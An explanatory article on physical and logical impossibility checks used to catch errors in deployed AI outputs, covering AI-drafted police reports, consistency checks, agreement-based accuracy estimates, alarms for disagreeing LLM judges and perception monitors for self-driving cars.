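# Physical impossibility checks as cheap sanity tests for deployed AI outputs

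## What an impossibility check is and why deployed AI needs one

An impossibility check is a test that flags when the outputs of an AI system cannot all be true together, given what people know about space, time, matter and logic. If the vision software in a car places two vehicles in the same spot at the same moment, it has made a mistake, and a short program can detect this without a record of where the vehicles were. Because the test needs no correct answer for comparison, engineers can run it on every output of a system already in use. Such checks exist for object detectors, combinations of sensors, predicted molecules and the answers of language models. They catch only errors that break a known constraint.

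Police reports illustrate both parts of this. In December 2025, the police department of Heber City, Utah, was testing software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings, and one draft said an officer had turned into a frog. Sergeant Keel told FOX 13, for *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, that the software had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The department was testing two programs, Code Four and Draft One. FOX 13 did not identify which one wrote the draft, but Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog Is Making* (2026) attributes it to Draft One, a product of the body-camera maker Axon.

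Nobody would have believed the report about the frog. A later draft was more instructive. The department staged a mock traffic stop for FOX 13 to see whether the software would produce another strange report, and the result was "fairly normal" but still needed corrections. Keel could supply them because he had made the stop. A reader who had not been there would have had much less information for finding the errors.

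Prosecutors in King County, Washington, had already run into an error of the second kind. In a September 2024 memo, which GeekWire obtained through a records request, they told local police that they would not accept report narratives written with AI. Their example was an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. They warned that a busy reviewer could easily miss the error, and the officer who signed the report would then have sworn to something false. The sentence is possible on its own, but it would be impossible if a duty log put the same officer across town at that hour, and a program could find that conflict.

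An impossibility check cannot help when everything an AI output describes is physically possible. In November 2026 an Arizona judge released a man whom a state trooper had arrested for drunk driving, because the arrest report ended with a notice that an AI tool had helped write it. Lund (2026), in *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*, lists what the report contained: a car at 100 miles per hour, a smell of alcohol, open containers, and six out of six signs of intoxication in the field tests. Everything on that list can happen, and nobody showed that any of it was wrong. But the judge could not tell how much of the narrative the software had written, and so could not decide whether there was probable cause.

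### Why the right answer is missing

Ground truth is the correct answer for a given input. Developers have it when they test a model before release, because they test on examples that people have already labelled, but they mostly lose it once the model is in use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found 15 that reported this problem. Labels arrive late or never, or someone acts on the output and so destroys the evidence.

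That last case is fairly common. Suppose a model predicts that a suspect will commit another crime if released, and a judge therefore keeps the suspect in jail. Nobody will ever learn whether the prediction was right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) raises this difficulty about legal predictions in general. Forecasts can be checked eventually, but no one can yet look up whether a prediction about 2035 is correct.

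People could label outputs after the fact, and for a single police report someone can easily watch the recording and compare. But this uses up the time the software was supposed to save, which Keel put at six to eight hours a week. Larger systems handle too much data for people to label. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, estimated that Tesla's cars would capture over a hundred times more images in one day than the largest image dataset of the time contained. Language model outputs are also hard to label because many answers to the same question can be acceptable, so labellers may not agree on what counts as correct (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). When the US standards institute NIST held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI, participants named the lack of good ground truth as a barrier. Rao, Keller and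 colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also report that human reviewers are costly and have difficulty keeping pace with the systems they watch.

A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for an impossibility check, because a neural network can be both wrong and very confident. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give this as one reason that safety-critical systems need a separate monitor, which engineers keep simple so that it is reliable. Another substitute is statistical monitoring. The method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), for instance, raises an alarm when incoming data have changed in a way likely to make the model worse. This is useful to whoever maintains the model, but it doesn't identify which outputs are bad. The absence of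 such a change is also only weak evidence that the model is working, since, as Naveed and colleagues point out, a model can go wrong while the distribution of its inputs stays the same.

An impossibility check tests whether a particular output could be right, often with a few lines of code. It provides evidence about that output when nobody can yet tell whether it is right.

### Hard and soft constraints

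Every check uses a constraint, a statement about what correct outputs look like. A hard constraint is one that no correct set of outputs can break, such as the fact that one body cannot be in two distant places at once. Correct outputs do occasionally break a soft constraint. For example, a car visible in one frame of a video is normally visible in the next, but a lorry may have driven in front of it.

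Some constraints are spatial. For example, two solid vehicles cannot occupy the same stretch of road at once. Kang and colleagues wrote a check for this after noticing that object detectors reported vehicles overlapping in unrealistic ways. The constraint is hard in three dimensions but soft in a flat image, where a car parked partly behind another correctly produces two overlapping boxes.

Other constraints are temporal. The men's 100-metre world record cannot get slower over time, so forecasts of 9.50 seconds for 2030 and 9.55 for 2035 contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues, who use this example, treat the constraint as absolute, but officials can annul a record. Many constraints that look absolute have similar exceptions, and whoever writes the check has to decide whether to include the exception or accept a rare false alarm.

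One logical constraint is that a team cannot win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 cup before the tournament also had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Checking that these two probabilities are consistent requires no other knowledge of football.

A cross-source constraint applies to two or more sources that describe the same scene. Self-driving cars often carry both cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A separate model finds objects in each sensor's data. To compare the two models' outputs, Kang and colleagues project the lidar model's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image and count the boxes that don't overlap any object the camera model found. If both sensors had a clear view and the count is above zero, one of the models has made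 an error.

Hard constraints give alarms that engineers can trust, but there are fewer of them than soft constraints, and they miss more errors. Fluri and colleagues chose mainly hard constraints because they wanted every violation to be a real fault, and they accepted that they would find fewer. Loosening a constraint flags more possible errors, which a person then has to sort.

### The formal statement

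The same paper gives the idea a general form. Let *f* be a model, let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be some inputs, and let *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ be the correct answers, which exist although nobody knows them. A consistency check consists of a relation *P* between inputs and a relation *Q* between outputs, both simple enough for a person to verify, such that

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⟹ *Q*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ).

If the inputs satisfy relation *P*, the correct answers must satisfy relation *Q*. The tester picks inputs that satisfy *P*, runs the model on them, and checks whether *Q* holds for the outputs *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ).

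Suppose *Q* does not hold. If every output were correct, each *f*(*x*ᵢ) would equal *y*ᵢ, and *Q* would hold. So we can conclude that at least one output is wrong without knowing the value of any *y*ᵢ.

The check can detect a contradiction, but identifying which number to distrust requires further evidence. In the World Cup example, *P* is the relation "the first event cannot happen without the second", and *Q* is "the first probability is no larger than the second". A model that answers 50% for the cup and 40% for the group stage violates *Q*. Raising the second number to 50%, lowering the first to 40%, or adjusting both could fix the contradiction, and the check gives no reason to prefer one of these repairs over another.

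Fluri and colleagues applied the scheme to chess engines, forecasts and legal judgments, but it isn't limited to one model answering several questions. With *n* = 1, it covers a single output that is impossible by itself, such as a report in which a man becomes a frog. It also covers lidar and camera inputs that go to separate models, since the contrapositive still holds.

The argument holds only if its premise, the implication, is true of the world. For a soft constraint the implication is only usually true, so a violation makes an error likely but not certain. Even a constraint that is hard in theory can become soft when the check is implemented. For example, one of the paper's checks requires a model to give the same forecast for two wordings of the same question. A language model wrote the rewordings, which were then checked by hand, but the paper acknowledges that a few may describe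 slightly different events.

Most of this began outside machine learning. Kang and colleagues adapted their "model assertions" from program assertions, which are conditions that a programmer writes into code and that must hold whenever the program runs, and they cite work by Goldstine in 1947 and Turing in 1949. The other source is the oracle problem in software testing, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains as the lack of any mechanism for deciding whether a program's output is correct. In 1998, T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed getting around this problem by running the program on several related inputs and testing the relation between the results. This technique is called metamorphic testing, and Fluri and colleagues call their own method an instance of it.

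### Scoring a check

A check can fail by missing an error or by flagging a correct output. How often these failures happen is described by four measures, which can be defined using an invented example. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, and people review all of them and find that 100 are wrong.

| | Check fires | Check does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30 | 70 | 100 |
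| Correct outputs | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 39 | 961 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that contain a real error, here 30 of 39, or 77%. Recall is the share of real errors that the check flags, 30 of 100, or 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags, 9 of 900, or 1%. A correctly programmed check of a hard constraint would have no false alarms.

A hard constraint gives zero false alarms only if the table counts the same unit that the check tests. If a check compares outputs in pairs, the table should count pairs, and a pair is wrong when either output is wrong. An engineer who counts single outputs instead will see false alarms, because when only one output in a pair is wrong, the check flags the correct one too.

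The fourth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is for checks that give a score, such as the number of unmatched lidar boxes, instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A yes-or-no check also has an AUROC, equal to (1 + recall − false alarm rate) / 2, which for the table is 0.645. This is low despite the check's precision of 77% because the check seldom fires, though it is usually right when it does.

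A check's precision also depends on how often the system it tests is wrong. Suppose a model improves until only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, while the check keeps its recall of 30% and its false alarm rate of 1%. The check now produces about 3 true alarms and 10 false ones, so its precision drops to roughly 23%. As models get better, a larger share of the alarms from soft constraints are therefore false. A hard constraint with no false alarms does not have this problem.

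In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) tested three language models with 36 relations, such as "reword the input and the answer should stay the same". They ran about 560,000 tests and reviewed 937 of the violations by hand. Terragni later reported that around 62% were real errors, which leaves about 350 false alarms in the sample. Language has few hard constraints, so some false alarms came from rewordings that changed the meaning, and others from answers that differed but were both acceptable.

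People who build checks tend to know their precision, because reading 937 alarms is manageable. Recall is harder to measure because someone has to find the errors the check missed. That means labelling a sample of the outputs it didn't flag, which is the work the check was meant to avoid. Where Cho and colleagues had labelled answers, comparing outputs with those labels exposed more faults than the relations did.

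## What a violation proves and what a pass proves

A violation of a hard constraint proves an error. Any other result only makes an error more or less likely, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate by how much.

Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs, 1% of them wrong, and a check fires on 20% of the wrong outputs and 0.1% of the right ones. The check produces 2,000 true alarms and 990 false ones, so an alarm raises the chance that an output is wrong from 1% to about 67% (the check's precision). The check passes the other 8,000 wrong outputs along with 989,010 right ones, so a pass lowers the chance that an output is wrong only from 1% to about 0.8%.

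The reason is easier to see in odds:

odds of error after the result = odds of error before × (chance of the result if the output is wrong) / (chance of the result if it is right).

If a check catches 20% of errors and flags 0.1% of correct outputs, an alarm multiplies the odds of error by 0.20/0.001, or 200. A pass multiplies them by 0.80/0.999, or about 0.8. The false alarm rate heavily affects the first number, but the second depends almost entirely on recall, the share of errors the check catches. A pass halves the odds of error only if the check catches half of all errors, and few impossibility checks come close to that.

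More checks help only if they catch different errors. If an output with a 1% chance of being wrong passes ten checks that each independently catch 20% of errors, that chance falls to about 0.1%. If all ten catch the same 20%, it falls only to 0.8%. Real sets of checks probably fall between these cases, because an error that is plausible and consistent with everything else will pass all of them.

### Counting errors from violations

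To use Bayes' rule this way, an engineer needs the error rate and the recall, and usually knows neither for a system in use. With a hard constraint, the engineer can prove that some minimum share of the outputs is wrong without knowing either. Suppose a check compares 20,000 outputs in 10,000 separate pairs, and 300 pairs break the constraint. Each of those 300 pairs contains at least one wrong output, and no output belongs to two pairs, so at least 300 of the 20,000 outputs, or 1.5%, are wrong.

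The pairs have to be separate, with no output appearing in more than one. If the engineer had compared one output with 300 others, a single mistake could have caused all 300 violations, and the count would prove only one error. When pairs overlap, the engineer can still get a valid bound by counting only violated pairs that have no output in common.

These results give no useful upper bound on the number of errors. The 9,700 pairs that passed may be entirely right, or they may contain errors that are consistent with each other. The best case for an upper bound is a model that gives yes-or-no verdicts on pairs of opposite claims, where exactly one claim in each pair is true. Each violated pair then contains exactly one error, and each passing pair contains either none or two. Even then, the total could be anywhere from 300 to 19,700 errors in 20,000 verdicts.

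When outputs are numbers, a violation also puts a lower bound on the size of the error. If two scores should be equal but differ, at least one is off by at least half the difference. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human and scores positions from −1 (lost) to 1 (won). They generated 200,000 positions without pawns and rotated or mirrored each one, which cannot change who is winning. In 0.6% of cases, the engine's scores for the two versions differed by more than 0.25. So for about 1,200 positions, at least one score was off by more than 0.125, although no human could have said what the right score was.

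They then used a search algorithm to look for positions that the engine scored inconsistently, and found up to nine times as many failures as with random positions. This is a good way to find bugs, but the count is a poor guide to the engine's error rate in ordinary use. A tester can extend a bound from tested outputs to untested ones only if the tests were chosen at random, and even then only with a margin for chance.

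The same counting works for errors that two models share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave two language models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is false. If both accept only the false claim, the counts can't distinguish them from two models that accept only the true one.

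Gorbett and colleagues prove that the verdicts alone allow no higher lower bound. If the models did not both accept both claims in a pair, the verdicts do not rule out that a claim they both accepted is the true one, so the pair might contain no shared error. More unlabelled data of the same kind does not help.

The study used test sets with known answers, so it could measure how far the bound fell below the true error rate. It covered 15 models with public weights and adjusted for their tendency to answer yes. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models both accepted was false, but the contradictions alone proved only that at least 2% to 11% was. A violation count like this is a sound minimum for the number of errors, but not a good estimate of it.

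### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Getting an estimate requires an assumption, and the usual one concerns how errors overlap. Take two classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and suppose each answers only yes or no. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be their error rates, and *e*₁₂ the chance that both are wrong on the same input. They agree when both are wrong, which has probability *e*₁₂, or when both are right, which has probability 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + *e*₁₂. Their agreement rate is therefore

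*a*₁₂ = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂.

Anyone can measure *a*₁₂ without labels, but the right side has three unknowns. The formula also requires exactly two possible answers, since with three or more, two classifiers can both be wrong and still disagree.

Now add a third classifier and assume that errors are independent, so that *e*₁₂ = *e*₁*e*₂ and likewise for the other pairs. The formula becomes

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂).

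There are three such equations, one for each pair, and three unknown error rates. Multiplying the two equations that contain *e*₁ and dividing by the third gives

(1 − 2*e*₁)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1).

If every pair agrees 82% of the time, each bracket on the right is 0.64. Taking the positive root, 1 − 2*e*₁ is 0.8 and the error rate is 0.10. The negative root gives an error rate of 0.90, because three classifiers that are nearly always wrong agree as often as three that are nearly always right. We can rule it out only by assuming that the classifiers do better than chance.

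The algebra is correct, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose the true error rate is 0.20 and both members of a pair are wrong together 11% of the time, compared with 4% if errors were independent. Agreement is then 1 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.22, which is again 0.82. Without the independence assumption, agreement of 0.82 is compatible with any error rate from 0.09 to 0.91. The lower end is the violation bound: every disagreement contains one error, so 18% disagreement means that at least 9% of answers are wrong. Assuming independence gives an estimate just above this minimum, which is too low when classifiers tend to fail on the same inputs.

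*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) derived this solution and tested it on NELL, a system that learns to sort noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "river". NELL has several classifiers for each category, which use different evidence: the phrase's spelling, or the adjectives, verbs or other words near it. The test covered 15 categories with about 20,000 labelled phrases each, and the labels were used only to score the estimates. With three classifiers and assumed independence, the estimated error rates differed from the true ones by 0.028. Some estimates fell outside the range from 0 to 0.5 that the method requires, which showed that the independence assumption was false.

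Their second method does not require independence. It chooses the error rates that fit the observed agreement while keeping the errors as close to independent as possible. This cut the deviation to 0.0049, although the method also used a fourth classifier, which may account for some of the improvement. On a harder task, in which classifiers used brain scans to tell which of two passages of a novel a person was reading, the deviation was 0.110 with four classifiers and 0.044 with eight.

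The second method relaxes the assumption less than it seems to. In the example above, it would still return 0.10 when the truth was 0.20, because it selects the error rates that bring the classifiers closest to independence, and 0.10 allows perfect independence. It did well on NELL because many of the classifiers there were rarely wrong, even though their errors were far from independent. Platanios and colleagues found that the rate of joint errors differed from the rate predicted by independence by, on average, about eight times the prediction. If three classifiers are each wrong 3% of the time, independence predicts that a given pair will be wrong together on 0.09% of inputs. Even if the real figure is nine times that, the estimated error rate is 2.2%, less than one percentage point off. The method is safest when classifiers are already accurate, and could mislead badly when they are not.

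A later paper, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), added impossibility checks based on two kinds of constraint. Some categories exclude each other, as city and animal do, and some contain others, as animal contains cat. If one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one is wrong, and the method considers that violation along with how often the classifiers agree. Constraints can also distinguish classifiers that are all right from classifiers that are all wrong. With seven mutually exclusive categories, reversing every label would put most phrases in six categories at once, which is impossible.

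The 2017 paper reports a test of this on about 554,000 noun phrases with six classifiers. The deviation was 0.152 with seven categories, against 0.260 for the 2014 method, and 0.180 with eleven categories, against 0.350. Majority voting, which treats the output of most classifiers as the truth, scored 0.238 and 0.303, so the 2014 method did worse than voting on this data. The 2017 paper also lists a deviation of 0.026 for the 2014 method on the original 15-category task, about five times what the 2014 paper reported. Both papers call the deviation a mean but define it as a sum over classifiers, so the figures are better for ranking methods within one experiment than for predicting how many percentage points an estimate will be off.

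Other estimates of this type also fail when errors are shared. In the oldest, from 1979, Dawid and Skene estimated how often doctors were wrong without knowing the true diagnoses. Gorbett and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene method to estimate a ceiling on shared error, but on film reviews the real shared error exceeded that ceiling for most pairs of models. Sensors can have common-mode errors, which affect all of them in the same way, and language models share mistakes too. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models that labelled tutoring conversations agreed with each other more than with the human consensus.

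### Two objections to the agreement formula

Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel, who has worked on the same problem with different mathematics, holds that the three-classifier solution is wrong. One of his objections is to the square root of (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1)(2*a*₂₃ − 1), which the 2014 paper uses to find the error rates. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) note that every rate on a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers, and argue that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if this root always were one too. But if errors are independent, the root is always such a ratio, because the product under it equals the square of (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂)(1 − 2*e*₃).

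Their other objection is sound. The 2014 solution assumes that errors are independent across all inputs, but errors that are independent among the true yeses and among the true noes usually aren't independent overall. Suppose 20% of inputs are yeses, and each of three classifiers misses half of the yeses at random and never errs on a no. Each has an error rate of 10%. Any two are both wrong on 5% of inputs, because all their errors fall among the yeses, so they agree on 90% of inputs. The formula then gives an error rate of 5.3%, about half the true rate. This is a serious weakness because real inputs often include a small group of difficult cases.

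*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) solves the version in which classifiers' errors are independent within each true label. Three yes-or-no classifiers can vote in eight patterns. The frequencies of these patterns narrow how common each label is, and how accurate each classifier is on it, to two mirror-image solutions. Someone who knows roughly how common the labels are can choose between them. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) also assumes independent errors and reduces the problem to estimating how common each label is.

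Corrada-Emmanuel's solution sometimes gives impossible results, such as an accuracy above 100% or a complex number, which prove that the classifiers' errors were not independent, as the solution assumes. This is an impossibility check on the evaluation itself, but a sensible-looking result does not prove that the errors were independent. In his experiments the best estimates were within about 1% of the truth, but even slight correlation between classifiers remained a problem.

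### Alarms that do not assume independence

The 2024 paper by Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues checks whether any possible answer key would let every classifier meet a given requirement, such as being right more than half the time on each label. This does not estimate their accuracy, but if no such key exists, at least one classifier fails the requirement, however their errors are related.

In the worked example, three language models grade another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as wrong, while GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 as right. Mistral Large can have caught more than half of the wrong answers only if there were fewer than 54 of them. GPT-4 Turbo can have recognised more than half of the right answers only if there were fewer than 94 of them, which would leave more than 187 wrong answers. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one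 of these two graders fails.

This argument is valid, and the answer key confirms its conclusion. The alarm could prove only that at least one grader failed, but the key shows that both did. Mistral Large caught 26 of the 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 21 of the 44 right ones.

The same data show that a pass proves little. The third grader, Claude Haiku, marked 146 answers as wrong and 135 as right, and did meet the requirement. The alarm did not fire when it compared Claude Haiku with Mistral Large, because both could have met the requirement if between 12 and 53 answers had been wrong. But Mistral Large had caught only 11% of the wrong answers. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm also cannot detect graders that all fail in the same way.

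Two papers from 2025 extend the method to three possible verdicts, but the argument in their worked example fails. The example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge reads two chatbot answers and prefers the first, prefers the second or declares a tie. One judge was GPT-4 and the other was a panel of the benchmark's creators. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) states that the two sets of votes rule out both judges being better than 50% on every verdict. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) states that an alarm set at any threshold above 46% would fire.

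One answer key refutes both statements. GPT-4 preferred the first answer 4 times and the second 18 times, and declared 3 ties. In six comparisons, the panel declared a tie where GPT-4 preferred the second answer. Suppose a tie is the correct verdict in two of those six, and GPT-4's verdict is correct everywhere else. The table shows how both judges score under this key.

| Correct verdict | Number of comparisons | GPT-4 right | Panel right |
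|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | 4 | 4 (100%) | 3 (75%) |
| Second is better | 16 | 16 (100%) | 10 (63%) |
| Tie | 5 | 3 (60%) | 5 (100%) |

Neither judge falls below 60% on any verdict, so an alarm set at 50% should not fire. Measured against human experts' votes, both judges did fall below 50% on some verdict, so the conclusion was true, but the judges' votes do not prove it. The claim that these alarms have "no false positives" holds only if the program that searches for answer keys makes no mistakes. A second program could check the search quickly, because 25 comparisons allow only 351 ways to divide the correct verdicts among the three options.

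## Checks on motion and position over time

Engineers can also check a single model against itself if it processes a series of readings from the same scene. A car on the road now was also a car a tenth of a second ago, and it was nearby. If a detector's outputs for successive video frames are inconsistent with this, at least one of them is probably wrong. Such checks catch intermittent errors but miss mistakes that the detector repeats in every frame.

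### Model assertions

Kang and colleagues built a tool that generates these checks from a short description. The user writes a function, Id, that gives each output an identifier so the tool can group outputs about the same thing. Another function, Attrs, lists the attributes that should stay the same within a group. The user also sets a time threshold, *T*, which is the shortest time in seconds for which anything should appear or disappear.

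In television news, for example, the identifier can be the name a face recognition model gives to a face, and the attributes can be gender and hair colour. The tool raises an alarm if the same name has brown hair in one frame and blond hair in another. It also raises an alarm if an identifier switches between absent and present more than once within *T* seconds. A car may drive into or out of view, but it is unlikely to do both within a second.

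Traffic video has no names to use as identifiers. Number plates could identify vehicles, but an object detector returns only boxes, which are rectangles around the objects it has found, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence score. Kang and colleagues therefore gave each new box a new identifier and kept it for as long as the box persisted. The identifier is a guess, so it can be wrong even when the boxes are right.

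Suppose *T* is one second and the video has ten frames per second. The detector finds a car in frames 1 to 20, finds nothing there in frames 21 and 22, and finds it again from frame 23. The car has disappeared and reappeared within 0.2 seconds, which is less than *T*, and this triggers a rule called flicker. The table lists this rule and four others from the same paper.

| Rule | Fires when | Lines of code | Precision, model errors only | Precision, including identifier errors |
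|---|---|---|---|---|
| flicker | a vehicle vanishes and returns within *T* | 60 | 96% | 100% |
| appear | a vehicle is present for less than *T* | 35 | 88% | 100% |
| multibox | three vehicle boxes overlap heavily in one frame | 28 | 100% | does not apply |
| ECG | a heart rhythm label changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| news | a face's attributes change within a scene | 39 | 100% | 100% |

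The multibox rule needs no identifier because it checks one frame at a time. Two overlapping boxes can be correct, but three usually mean the detector has counted one vehicle three times. The ECG rule applies to a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor reports atrial fibrillation, so the rule's threshold comes from medical convention rather than physics.

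The line counts include helper functions, such as one that computes how far two boxes overlap. Without these, every rule fits in 25 lines. But the rules need frequent readings. Kang and colleagues did not test for flicker on a driving dataset with two frames per second, because a car can easily leave the picture in half a second.

To measure precision, they sampled 50 alarms from each rule and checked by hand whether the model had made an error. In six of the appear alarms and two of the flicker alarms, the model's boxes were right and only the identifier was wrong. With samples this small, the true precision of appear could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%, and even 50 correct alarms out of 50 is compatible with a true precision of about 94%.

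The model was very confident about some of its errors. Kang and colleagues took the ten most confident errors that each traffic rule found, and these included boxes at the 94th percentile of the model's confidence. A monitor that looks for low confidence would have missed them. The figure means less for flicker, because a missed car has no box and therefore no confidence score, so they averaged the scores of the boxes in the surrounding frames.

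The researchers did not measure recall on model errors for any of these rules. Their closest figure is for human errors. They bought labels for 1,000 video frames from Scale AI, a labelling company, and found that 32 of the 469 boxes had the wrong class. A rule that the same vehicle must keep the same class caught 4 of the 32, or 12.5%.

### A rule for disappearing objects

A later study, *TorchQL* (Naik, Stein and colleagues, 2024), did measure recall. It presents a query language for writing checks on model outputs. The team tried it on the outputs of OneFormer, then among the best vision models, for 15,000 frames from Cityscapes, a set of videos filmed from a moving car.

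They developed their main rule in steps. The model had found at least one pedestrian in 4,591 frames. Keeping only consecutive frames with different pedestrian counts cut this to 3,638, but many of those people had just walked into or out of the picture. The final rule matches boxes across three consecutive frames and fires if a pedestrian is in the centre of the first frame, appears again in the second and is missing from the third. That left 627 frames, and the search took about 43 seconds. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, describe a similar, older method in which a monitor follows objects through a video and flags a possible missed detection whenever a track breaks off.

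For the test, Naik and colleagues applied the rule to every kind of object, and it flagged 6,264 disappearances. Cityscapes has ground truth for only 500 of the 15,000 frames, including 113 of the flagged frames. The model had missed an object in 71 of these 113, which gives a precision of 62.8%. The model made 1,388 errors in total, so recall was only 5.1%. The recall figure divides a count of frames by a count of objects, so the true recall would be slightly higher if some frames contained several missed objects.

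A second rule flags vehicles that move implausibly fast. The fastest was a bicycle that seemed to leap forward because the model's first box covered only part of it and the next covered all of it. Naik and colleagues set the cutoff at the 99th percentile of speeds in the model's own output, so the rule tests for unusual speeds more than impossible ones. All 36 flagged frames that had ground truth contained an error, but recall was 2.6%. Even if the two rules never caught the same error, together they would have found under 8% of all errors. Neither rule can flag a pedestrian whom the model misses in every frame.

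The TorchQL rule's 62.8% is lower than the 96% that Kang and colleagues found for flicker, but the two rules require different evidence. The flicker rule fires only if the vehicle reappears. A car that is present, absent and present again within a second was almost certainly there throughout, unless something briefly hid it. The TorchQL rule doesn't require the object to reappear, so it also fires when a pedestrian steps behind a van and stays there.

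The two studies also scored alarms differently. Kang and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if they found any wrong output in the frames it flagged. Naik and colleagues counted one as correct only if the model had missed a real object in the third frame. If the model had invented an object in the first two frames and then dropped it, they would have counted the alarm as false even though it pointed to a real error.

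The videos and models differed as well. The flicker test used footage from a traffic camera, while in Cityscapes the camera itself moves, so objects leave the view faster. The flicker test also used an older detector trained on still images. A weaker model makes more errors, which raises the precision of a soft constraint, as explained earlier. Neither paper measures how much each difference matters.

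Results on perception monitors often conflict like this. Ferreira and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and concluded that they could not say definitively which techniques work, because evaluation methods differed and experiments contradicted each other. They also cite an earlier comparison in which several monitors performed badly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

### Comparing motion with physical limits

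The flicker and disappearance rules test only whether an object is present. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, also test how it moves. At each update, a car's perception system reports an object's position (*x*, *y*), its speed *v* and its heading *θ*. The check takes two successive reports, *δt* seconds apart, and estimates the acceleration and turn rate that would connect them:

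*a* = (*v*₂ − *v*₁) / *δt*, *ω* = (*θ*₂ − *θ*₁) / *δt*.

It then predicts where the object should be at the second report, on the assumption that it accelerated and turned at a constant rate in between. For the *x* coordinate, the prediction is

*x*₁ + *v*₁ *δt* cos *θ*₁ + ½ *δt*² (*a* cos *θ*₁ − *v*₁ *ω* sin *θ*₁),

and the formula for *y* is similar. The check fires if the acceleration or the turn rate exceeds a physical limit by more than its margin of error, or if the predicted and reported positions are further apart than their combined margins of error. The paper's limits are 7 m/s² for speeding up or braking, and 90° in 0.2 seconds for turning.

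The margins of error determine how small an error the check can detect. Suppose an object moves at a steady speed, and the second report gives that speed wrongly by an amount *dv*. The check computes an acceleration of *dv*/*δt*. This figure depends on two speed measurements, and if each is uncertain by Δ*v*, independent errors combine to √2 Δ*v*, which makes the acceleration uncertain by √2 Δ*v*/*δt*. An alarm therefore requires *dv*/*δt* − √2 Δ*v*/*δt* to exceed the limit *a*max, so the smallest detectable error is

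*dv*min = *a*max *δt* + √2 Δ*v*.

With an interval of 0.1 seconds, a limit of 5 m/s² and a speed uncertainty of 1 m/s, this is 0.5 + 1.41, or about 1.9 m/s. With the paper's limit of 7 m/s², it is about 2.1 m/s.

Most of that threshold comes from measurement uncertainty. Even with instantaneous updates, the check could not detect an error below 1.4 m/s, so better speed measurements would help more than a stricter limit. The margin also prevents false alarms. A car on a dry road can brake at around 9 m/s², which exceeds the paper's limit. But at an interval of 0.1 seconds, the margin adds 14 m/s², so the check fires only above about 21 m/s², which no ordinary car can reach by braking. The turn test is even looser. With the paper's heading uncertainty of 10°, it fires only if an object's heading jumps by at least about 59° in 0.1 seconds.

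The acceleration test cannot detect a constant speed error. If every report gives a speed that is 3 m/s too high, the difference between successive speeds is unchanged, and so is the estimated acceleration. Only the position test can catch the error, because the object does not travel as far as its reported speed implies. In 0.1 seconds, however, the prediction overshoots by only 30 centimetres. If each position is uncertain by 10 centimetres in both x and y, as in the paper's theoretical example, the combined margin for the two positions is 28 centimetres, before any allowance for uncertain speed and heading. At an interval of 0.05 seconds, a constant error would have to be more than 5.7 m/s to exceed that margin.

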